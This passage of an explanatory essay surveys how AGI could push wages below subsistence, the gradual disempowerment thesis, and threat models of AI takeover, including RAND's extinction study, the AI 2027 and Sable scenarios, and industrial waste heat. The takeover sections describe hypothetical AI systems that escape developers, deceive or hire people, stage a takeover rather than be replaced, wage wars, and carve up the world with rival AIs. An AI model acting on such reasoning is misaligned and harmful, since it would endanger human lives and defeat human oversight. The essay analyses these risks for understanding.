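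Directed work could also help robots replace the workers sooner. Developers already train robots on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. A camera on a repair worker's head would record the unusual faults and improvised fixes that textbooks leave out, and AI systems could use those recordings to train robots for the same job.

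## What happens to wages and influence as people are needed less?

Machines have been replacing human labour for two centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment. Smith (2024) points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, although machines took over many tasks in between. New jobs also appeared, such as dance therapist, a job nobody had in 1950.

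But past machines took over some tasks and left people the rest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as economists use the term here, could do every task a person can, including any new ones people might otherwise have moved into. Economists disagree about what would then happen to wages. Much of their argument starts from a principle they first worked out for trade between countries.

### Comparative advantage

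The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything. He still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs, because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would, so they can have one even in a job they do worse than everyone else.

Smith's 2026 repost of the essay gives the example of an AI system that could produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. Suppose she would produce only $20 as an engineer.

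| Who does what | Doctor's work | Engineer's work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI treats the patient, human does the engineering | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
| Human treats the patient, AI does the engineering | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |

The AI system is five times better at medicine, but sending it to the clinic would waste its time. The human gets the job.

Her wage could fall anywhere between the $20 an hour she could earn as an engineer and the $200 that is the most anyone would pay her. If food and rent cost her $30 for every hour she works, then at a wage of $25 she is better off than she would be as an engineer and her employer makes a profit, but she can't afford to live. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that either will gain enough to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle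 doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who will get most of the gains.

### The price of a copy

The doctor keeps her job because the AI system is busy elsewhere. Its owner could simply run a second copy. If the copy costs $5 an hour, including its share of the chips, electricity and repairs, and does five times as much medicine as she does, then an hour of her work is worth only $1 to anyone who could rent the copy instead. In general,

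human wage ≤ hourly cost of the machine × (human output ÷ machine output).

She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but it pays a dollar an hour.

Smith answers that the machine's hourly cost includes the value of whatever else it could have been doing. If computing power is so scarce that an hour of it rents for $2,000, the formula gives a limit of $400, which is more than her work is worth to patients, so the machine doesn't push her wage down. Smith thinks making more chips would not necessarily change this, because a society with more AI is richer and finds more uses for it. He argues that comparative advantage still matters however abundant AI becomes, as long as somebody has to choose where to use it.

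The answer works if the supply of AI is limited by something that people don't need themselves. Chip factories are a good candidate. Smith cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of building one doubles every four years. People don't need AI chips to live, so a shortage of them limits AI without hurting people. Energy and land are different, because AI systems and people both use them. Smith notes that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars made it more profitable to use city land for something other than stables, and most of the horses disappeared. He also mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s, which historians think cash crops made worse. Distant buyers could pay more for the use of the land than local people could pay for food.

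Smith's argument is less optimistic than his title. He expects most governments to tax or restrict AI before they let their citizens starve. In the repost he says readers can take the essay as a case for some limit on data centres, so that the centres never take too much of the land and energy people need.

### The case for starvation wages

Matthew Barnett reaches a much darker conclusion in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He guesses that there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to stay alive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output,

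Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, more labour means a lower wage if nothing else changes. An AI system that can replace a worker counts as labour.

How far wages fall depends on what else grows, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI multiplies the labour supply by ten while capital and technology stay the same, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages don't fall at all. But if output also depends on land, which nobody can make more of, b might be only 0.3. Wages then fall by about 21% when labour and capital both grow tenfold. When both grow a thousandfold, wages fall by half, and technology would have to become twice as productive to restore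 them.

Barnett thinks technology may well do this for many years, because AI systems would do both research and ordinary work, but not forever. If productivity grew by only 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, scarce land and energy start to matter more, as they did before the Industrial Revolution.

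In the pre-industrial world, when wages fell too low to live on, people died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. Machines that can do all the same work would remove this floor on wages, so pay could keep falling until it reached the cost of running an AI system, which might use less energy than a person and never get tired.

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that people could starve even if comparative advantage holds, and both think competition for land and energy would be the cause. Smith expects sensible governments and bottlenecks in chipmaking to prevent this. Barnett also allows for regulation, customers who prefer to deal with humans, and a period in which people don't trust AI systems to manage things, but he doesn't expect these to last for a century.

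### Two models of full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens on the way to full automation. It divides all work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do harder tasks. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds up the rest. This makes people who do the tasks that machines can't valuable.

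Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, with capital K measured so that one unit does as much work as one worker. For the degree of complementarity used in the paper's simulations, total output while labour is scarce is

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L].

Labour stays scarce as long as capital per worker (K/L) is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so without further investment workers would lose their scarcity once machines could do 82% of tasks. After that, some people have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. With the paper's starting values, the wage falls about 64%, from 1.40 to 0.50, the amount a worker in the model would produce without machines.

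Wages can therefore collapse while some tasks still require people. More capital delays the collapse by making those tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
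| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then begin to recover around year nine |

The paper's results depend most on whether it assumes that there are always harder tasks for people to move on to. If there are, wages can rise forever, provided automation isn't too fast. The paper's formulas and parameter values imply that wages grow fastest when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9% a year, and that they stop growing in the long run if it shrinks by 18% a year or more. If there is a limit to how hard a task people can do, because a human brain can only do so much, wages collapse when machines reach that limit, however much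 people save.

Even an endless tail of tasks that are harder to automate may not keep wages rising if some essential resource is fixed. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. But if machines do research as well as production, technology can improve so fast that wages rise again after a collapse. The paper doesn't model both effects together, so it doesn't show which would be stronger.

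A government could also keep some jobs human by law or custom, such as those of priests and judges, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". In one simulation, a planner who wants the fastest wage growth slows automation from year 14, and wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost everything it could have produced. A country that did this alone would soon be far poorer than its neighbours, and probably weaker too.

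Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts or live performance. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so machines eventually do all of it. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because replacing them isn't worth the computing power.

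A person's wage then equals, at most, the value of the computing power needed to do their job. This doesn't go to zero, because that computing power could always do something else useful. But it stops rising with the economy. If all human work is equivalent to H units of computing power and machines supply Q, labour's share of income can't exceed

H ÷ (Q + H).

If computers have 99 times the computing power of all human brains combined, workers get at most 1% of income. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that civilisation might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. If it did, workers' share would be around one part in 10²⁶, assuming eight billion brains at the higher estimate.

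Restrepo nonetheless concludes that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. A representative group of workers could, in principle, move to a zone without AI, produce things in the old way and earn at least the old wage, so a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much to stay. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the starting points differ. Restrepo starts with an economy that has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh's workers start with plenty of capital and lose the premium it gave them. Restrepo's conclusion also applies only to workers as a group, and some could lose badly.

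Restrepo acknowledges that the argument for the no-AI zone fails if production depends on other finite resources, such as land and energy, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He replies that AI would help expand their supply, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents combined would still rise. That is reassuring for people who own land, but tenants would have to pay rent out of wages that might have fallen.

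### What the labour market shows so far

In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated the "Canaries" study. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. The gap might exist because AI is doing the simple work that companies used to give beginners, though exposed industries such as software have had other reasons to hire fewer people.

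An earlier Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), however, found that chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker. Both findings could be right, since an employer can stop recruiting juniors without cutting anyone's pay.

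Neither study can show what full automation would do, because both observe economies in which people still do most of the work. Steady or rising wages now wouldn't rule out a collapse later. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb steadily until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. Fewer jobs for young programmers wouldn't prove that a collapse was coming either, because other jobs could multiply.

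### Living without a wage

A person whose wage collapses could still live well on other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but still leave most people much better off. They run Mechanize, a company trying to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their reasoning is sound, if incomplete. If machines produce far more than people do now, there will be more income, and it will go to whoever owns the machines or can tax them.

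A household that needs $20,000 a year and earns 5% on its investments must have $400,000 invested to live without working. A household with $4,000 invested would get $200 a year. Faster growth might raise the return, and even small savings could grow large if left alone for decades, but someone with no wage has to spend their savings on food. The effect of a collapse in wages would therefore depend heavily on when in a person's life it came. Someone who lost their job at 60 with a house and a pension might hardly notice it, while a 20-year-old could lose their only way of ever buying a share in the machines.

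Everyone else would depend on public transfers or charity. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Either would require governments to change how they raise money. Korinek observes in a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, that the whole tax system assumes people earn wages. A country with large data centres could tax those instead. A poor country that had relied on exporting clothes or running call centres might have neither wages nor data centres to tax, and its citizens would need help from governments they can't vote for. They seem the most likely to end up without wages, capital or transfers.

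All of this assumes that courts and officials keep enforcing people's property rights, which they might not do if humans lose power. Barnett allows in his Epoch AI essay that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Smith worries that AI systems might come to own themselves, in which case the profits would no longer go to humans. Restrepo points to a related loss. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but under AGI it would barely change. Workers would then have less bargaining power, because stopping work would do little damage.

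### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future as they are needed less, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Modern societies serve people fairly well, partly because voters and customers demand it and partly because economies, cultures and states need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much the second reason matters. As AI supplies the labour and the thinking, that need goes away, and votes and purchases may not be enough to keep societies serving people well.

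Companies pay people because they need workers, and the workers spend their wages on food, homes and holidays, so companies produce those. If income moves from wages to the owners of AI, companies will produce more of what those owners want to buy. A growing part of the economy might make chips and power stations for AI companies. This could happen without anyone disliking people, because workers would account for a shrinking share of spending.

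Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. This has limited how harmful a way of life could become, since communities that adopted a ruinous one tended to shrink or abandon it. AI systems can now write songs and news, and serve as a person's friend or adviser. Ideas could therefore spread because they suit the systems that produce and select them, even if they harm the people who hear them. Some of these ideas might persuade people that losing influence is natural, or even fair.

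States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, so rulers have a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. Governments funded by oil often manage with much less consent because they rely less on taxing their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect on a democracy. If machines also did the policing, a general strike would not stop anything, and there would be no soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

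People who lose influence over the economy, government or culture can often use their influence over the other two to recover it. When factory owners had too much power, workers used votes and newspapers to get labour laws. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken people's influence over all three at the same time. Companies that earned most of the income could fund lobbying and media, making it harder to pass laws that protect wages. A government that no longer needed popular support would have little reason to resist that lobbying. People who got their news and friendships from AI might see nothing to object to. Each loss would make the others harder to reverse, until people could not recover their influence even if they all wanted to.

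Critics object that this argument assumes people would be strangely passive. If AI systems do what their owners and users ask, then people can ask them to look for this danger and help prevent it. Power doesn't have to come from labour. Shareholders control companies they have never worked for, and pensioners have a good deal of political influence. On this view, people would lose control only if they chose to give it away or if the AI systems were misaligned, which is the more familiar danger of AI takeover.

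The reply is that people can collectively lose control even if an AI system serves each of them faithfully. A company director may see that replacing staff weakens the customers and voters on whom everyone relies, but if she keeps her staff, a competitor will still replace theirs. Her AI adviser would correctly tell her that she can't fix this alone. A government that is afraid of falling behind its rivals faces the same problem. Pensioners are also weaker evidence than they look, because they live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to need pensions themselves.

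Much then depends on whether AI makes it easier for people to act together, which it might do by helping governments negotiate treaties and check that others are keeping them. But governments would have to reach those agreements while strikes and taxes still gave ordinary people some power over the state. Even if the critics are right that owners would stay in charge of their machines, most people own very little and would depend on the owners to keep supporting them.

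## How could people die while AI systems gain control?

Gradual disempowerment could leave everyone alive, but a violent takeover could kill a great many people before any AI system held lasting power. An AI system might kill people because their deaths make its takeover more likely to succeed. It might kill people during a takeover attempt that fails. It might make threats and then carry them out. Or rival AI systems might fight a war in places where people live. These deaths could happen even if no AI system hated people and the eventual winner would have been willing to spare them.

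### Killing to win

The death toll would probably depend on how strong the AI system was. Ryan Greenblatt writes in his notes for Redwood Research that the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. He expects a weaker system to kill more, because it would have more trouble securing victory any other way. A very capable system might disable every army's communications in an afternoon and have no reason to harm the soldiers. A weaker one might have to wreck the power grid that the army uses, which would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

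The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar point in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A weak AI system might have to kill people to make sure they were no threat, but a very powerful one could protect itself from them using a trivial share of its resources.

Greenblatt doubts that an AI system would prevent many of these deaths if it cared about human survival only enough to devote a tiny share of its resources to it. Suppose the system would give up one millionth of what it could gain by winning in order to spare people. If killing them would raise its chance of winning from 70% to 80%, sparing them would mean giving up a tenth of that gain, 100,000 times more than it would accept. It would spare them only if doing so lowered its chance of winning by less than one in a million. The same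 small preference might be enough to save people after the system had won.

Killing people would also have disadvantages for the AI system. Greenblatt notes that it might keep more human allies for a transitional period if it killed fewer people. Allies could guard its data centres, repair its machines and argue on its behalf. In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, American intelligence agencies worry mainly that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. A government that sheltered such a system would presumably insist that it not harm that country's citizens.

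But such an alliance would endanger other people, because the ally's enemies would become the AI system's enemies. It would also last only as long as the AI system needed protection.

### Failed attempts and threats

An AI system could kill many people in an attempted takeover even if it isn't capable of finishing it. It might overestimate its abilities, or it might know the odds are poor and try anyway. For example, if its developers planned to replace it next month, it might prefer a takeover attempt with a 5% chance of success to waiting, which would give it no chance.

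Greenblatt thinks mass deaths become more likely if there are many different rogue systems, because at least one of them might benefit from something like a pandemic. If there were 20, and each independently had a 3% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

A failed AI takeover might save lives later, since governments that had lived through one would probably take the next attempt more seriously. One reader of Soares's essay suggests that in many scenarios where an all-powerful AI system eventually appears, a weaker one will have already tried and failed to wipe people out. Axios reports that researchers are also working on kill switches and other safeguards that could stop a rogue system. Greenblatt points out that some precautions could reduce deaths from failed attempts even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover. Stocks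 of food and medicine might be an example.

Christiano lists threats among the ways a weak AI system could end up killing many people. The deaths would come from threats that people didn't believe or refused to give in to. Governments could reasonably refuse if they thought the AI system was bluffing or would only demand more next time. The AI system might then carry out the threat to make its next one more convincing. If it was dealing with several countries at once, it might attack one mainly to persuade the others.

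### War between AI systems

Christiano thinks war between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The more familiar argument is that an AI system would kill people out of indifference, because they and their planet contain material it could use. Christiano considers this possible but less likely than deaths from war, from a weak system's takeover, or from an AI system having a particular preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre.

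His reasoning depends on how much an AI system gains by growing slightly faster. If it has no rivals, it gains almost nothing, because the resources will still be there next week. But a few days' lead over an equally strong rival could win it a much larger share of them.

Suppose two AI systems at war own the same number of factories, and one stops expanding for a week to move people to safety. If factories double every year, the system that paused ends up 1.3% smaller than its rival. If they double every ten days, it ends up 38% smaller, which might be enough to lose the war. An AI system that mildly preferred to keep people alive could therefore decide that protecting them was too risky. Each side would also have reason to destroy the power stations and ports the other relied on, even if people relied on them too.

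Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He suspects he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for a single AI system to gain a decisive advantage. If one system can become far more powerful than the others within weeks, any war will be short and the winner will soon no longer be rushed. The danger Christiano describes is greatest when several systems remain about equally powerful for months or years.

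AI systems might also avoid war by making a deal, though people would not necessarily benefit. Readers of Soares's essay point out that rival systems could agree to divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. One compares this to colonialism, in which the colonial powers, and factions within the conquistadors' expeditions, constantly fought each other but still conquered other peoples.

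### Could an AI system kill everyone?

An AI system could win a war without killing everyone, and killing everyone is much harder. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this.

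The team asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, but did not consider whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. The table combines Vermeer's account with passages from the study that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Threat | Finding | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | There are too few weapons to reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
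| Engineered diseases | The team could not rule out extinction | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Somebody would have to make enormous amounts of gas in secret |

The team considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war: a government could build AI into its launch decisions, an AI system could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or an AI system could take control of the weapons itself. Vermeer writes that even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive and could rebuild the species.

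Diseases are more dangerous because they spread by themselves, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could be enough for humanity to recover. A disease would have to kill about 99.99996% of eight billion people to leave only 3,000. The team thought that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI system would then have to find the people the diseases hadn't reached.

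Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

An attacker could also combine methods. According to the study, a disease would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived. The survivors of one catastrophe would also be more vulnerable to the next, even a natural one.

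The team concluded that an AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant weapons or factories, the ability to deceive or persuade people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people. AI systems clearly lacked the last of these in early 2026. RAND's researchers also argue that people would have time to respond. For example, it would be hard to hide the production of so much gas, and people could isolate once they knew a pandemic had begun.

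People can only respond to a danger they have noticed. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that governments and developers have no common framework for analysing such risks. They do not agree on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objects that the study looked at the wrong problem. The Observatory sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. It also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Germans killed about 1,150 people by bombing Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI system that gained control this way could later cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

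At the same ratio, about a million deaths today could make the whole world surrender. That figure is only an illustration. It leaves out everyone else who died in the invasion, and the Dutch mostly expected to live through the occupation. People who believed that an AI system meant to kill them all would have much less reason to stop fighting.

The Observatory also doubts that the AI system would need robots to do its work. It could hire people instead, perhaps with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, and lie to them about what the work was for.

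A reader replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that loss of control would not make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as has happened in many genocides, and that the AI system would not need to act quickly.

Both sides can be right, because they describe different periods. RAND's findings suggest that fighting alone is unlikely to kill everyone while people can still hide, resist and cut off the AI system's electricity. The findings give much less reason to think people would survive after they have lost.

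### Two written scenarios

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in the one where companies and governments keep racing, everyone dies. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI system called Agent-4. Each copy thinks about 50 times as fast as a person, and the company's researchers can barely follow their work. Agent-4 has almost no concern for what people want, but it doesn't try to escape, because its developers will let it design its successor as long as it seems loyal.

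These researchers are among the first people to stop being useful. In the scenario, the rest of humanity is dispensable by 2030, when an AI system called Consensus-1 controls the world. By then most people wouldn't resist it, and they trust it more with each week that passes without treachery. Consensus-1 spends about three months covering the prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, building around the places where people live. In the middle of the year it decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It kills most of them within hours with biological weapons that have already spread unnoticed, sends drones after the survivors, and stores scans of the victims' brains.

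Consensus-1 has already won by the time it kills people, and it kills them because they are in the way. The ending is therefore a good example of the Observatory's claim that control can come long before extinction, but not of the deaths from conflict that worry Christiano.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks such a clean victory is unlikely. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI system in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI system can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

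He estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, rapid testing and quarantine by a factor of three, and better immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut spread 18-fold. Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to one or fewer, and the disease would stop spreading.

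These defences wouldn't have to be perfect. Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would even partly fail would deter an AI system that already held a powerful position. This seems right for Consensus-1, which would gain very little by killing people and could lose a lot if the attack went wrong. The same risk would be less likely to deter a system that expected people to shut it down soon.

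Buterin accepts that his argument depends on three conditions: local authorities that the AI system doesn't control must run physical security, the system must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. In *AI 2027*, the system captures the political institutions well before 2030, so it might control the filters and sensors too. The defences would have to be in place and under independent control before that happened.

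He therefore prefers a world in which several groups keep pace with each other to one dominated by a single AI system. Christiano's argument about war seems to support the opposite view, that a single dominant system would be better. Much depends on the rivals' goals, because a second AI system that works for people could protect them, while one that pursues its own goals could give the first a reason to grow faster at people's expense.

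Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, follows an AI system called Sable that escapes from the company that made it. Sable needs people at first because it has no robots to keep the power stations running. It works in secret through people it pays or deceives, and later releases an engineered disease that kills many people but does not destroy civilisation. The survivors need AI to help treat the disease and replace lost workers, so they give AI more computers and build more robots. Once the machines can maintain themselves, Sable no longer needs people, and those who are left die as it takes over the planet.

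Sable therefore kills people while it still needs others, whereas Consensus-1 waits until it needs nobody. Neither kills everyone before it can survive alone, so both stories meet the hardest of RAND's requirements. The stories are limited as evidence, because a story can show that a series of events is coherent, but each added detail makes that exact series less likely.

### The threat of a rival superintelligence

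People who could no longer fight an AI system might still be dangerous to it because of what they could build. Soares argues that a humanity which has just produced one superintelligence could produce another if left alone, and that the second could be a serious opponent to the first even if people themselves stood no chance. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than protecting everything the AI system owned from whatever they built next. It would also be easier than watching everyone, since clever people would keep trying to get around the surveillance.

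This argument applies even to an AI system that has no use for people's land or bodies. It also gives such a system a reason to act before anyone can build a rival.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, replies in the comments that guarding people would take few resources. An AI society could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human without using much energy compared with what human bodies use. The officers could also run the place where people lived, so much of that energy would be needed to look after people anyway. The AI society would already have the technology, because it would protect everything else it owned in the same way.

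The burden of guarding everyone depends heavily on timing. As a rough estimate, suppose that each of eight billion people has three guards, and that each guard uses 100 watts, about as much as a human body. The guards would need 2.4 trillion watts in total, roughly two thirds of the electricity the world generates now. That would be a huge burden for an AI system that had only just taken over, but less than one part in 100 trillion of the power available to one that had captured most of the Sun's light.

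An AI system might not need to guard everyone. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence without large numbers of advanced chips, and few factories can make them. If the system controlled those factories and the existing data centres, people would have few chips left to use. Soares could answer that people might hide some chips, or find a way to build a superintelligence with far fewer, but the AI system could also look for better methods and would probably find them first.

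An AI system could also kill only the people who knew how to build a rival. Fewer people would die than in an extinction, but this might not prevent rivals for long, because others could learn from books and the remaining machines. The system would have to destroy that knowledge or keep watching the next generation.

Greater ability makes it easier for an AI system both to kill people and to guard them, so it doesn't settle which the system would choose. Shulman's argument is stronger for a secure superintelligence with plenty of robots, which could watch people using almost none of its resources. Soares's argument is stronger for the period just after a takeover. An AI system might then be able to survive without people but have too few machines to watch them all, and people in a hidden laboratory could still build something that could defeat it.

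## Would industrial growth leave Earth habitable, and what would sparing it cost?

A superintelligence that had nothing to fear from people could still kill them by expanding its industry, because factories, data centres and power stations give off heat, take up land and release gases. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects that an AI system with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. He mentions boiling oceans and the dismantling of the Earth as possible causes. But he also thinks the system could avoid this while giving up very little.

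### Waste heat

People use about 18 trillion watts, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, whether it powers a car or a chip. About 173,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the Earth, which reflects roughly 30% and absorbs the remaining 122,000 trillion, according to Freethink's *“Stopping climate change” is the wrong goal*. Human waste heat is therefore about 0.015% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

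The Earth's temperature is steady when it radiates as much energy as it takes in. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a 1% increase in heat raises the temperature by only about a quarter of 1%. The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If waste heat equals a fraction f of absorbed sunlight, the new temperature in kelvin is roughly

288 × ∜(1 + f).

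| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today's energy use | Warming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.015% (today) | 0 | 0.01 °C |
| 1% | 6.1 | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 9.4 | 7 °C |
| 100% | 12.7 | 54 °C |

The real warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

At ordinary growth rates, waste heat is a distant problem. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates that a civilisation whose energy use grew by about 1% a year would make its planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) describes a calculation by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith in which growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use, brings the surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Their calculation seems to start from roughly the whole world's energy use, but only AI's small share is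 growing that fast. Starting from AI's electricity alone would add several decades, although the heat would kill people long before the surface reached boiling point.

An industrial explosion would be much faster. If all energy use doubled twice in six years, as Damon Binder expects of electricity, and then doubled every year, waste heat would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs after about ten years and 100% after about 17. People might notice very little for the first decade but be unable to live outdoors a few years later.

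The amount of warming also depends on the energy source. Nuclear power, fossil fuels and sunlight beamed down from space all add heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. Even if the whole planet reflected no sunlight, the formula would give a warming of 27 °C, half the figure in the last row of the table. An economy that ran on ground-level solar power would threaten people mainly by taking their farmland.

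AI systems would have their own reasons to limit the heat, since chips are harder to cool on a hot planet. But that might not save anyone, because many chips can run at 80 °C, and the planet could become far too hot for people to survive before overheating became a serious problem for the machines.

Industry could ruin the climate in other ways. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano calls this more plausible and more important than the loss of sunlight. For example, a chemical industry 100 times the size of today's might leak enough of the heat-trapping gases RAND studied to make the Earth uninhabitable, unless somebody prevented it.

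### Living things as fuel

AI systems might also burn the biosphere for energy. Nate Soares argues in the same essay that an AI system could draw energy from both the biosphere and the Sun, and that an indifferent system would gain by doing so if burning plants and animals yields more energy than it takes to collect them. He recalls, from an old calculation he had not rechecked, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day.

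Biologists estimate that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning dry plant matter releases about 40 billion joules per tonne of carbon it contains, so burning the whole biosphere would release about 2.2 × 10²² joules, roughly the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight in two days. For land alone, which holds most of the biomass, the figure is closer to six days. Soares's figure of ten days is somewhat high as an average, though a dense forest could well exceed it.

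The biosphere's value as fuel depends on when an AI system burned it. At today's rate of energy use, 2.2 × 10²² joules would last humanity nearly 40 years, so it could tempt an AI system whose industry was still confined to Earth. The Sun gives off the same amount in about 60 millionths of a second, so the fuel would matter far less once industry could capture much of the Sun's output. Christiano calls the gain from burning the biosphere a rounding error compared with the time an AI system might lose by keeping the planet habitable.

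Human bodies hardly matter as fuel at any stage. They contain about 0.01% of the carbon in living things, and burning it would supply a day and a half of current energy use. An AI system that burned the biosphere would kill people mainly by destroying their food.

### Collecting the Sun's light

Industrial growth on Earth has a limit, because the planet can only radiate so much heat. Space is a better place for a very large industry, and the Sun's power output is about 21 trillion times what people use now. A Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun, would capture much or all of its light.

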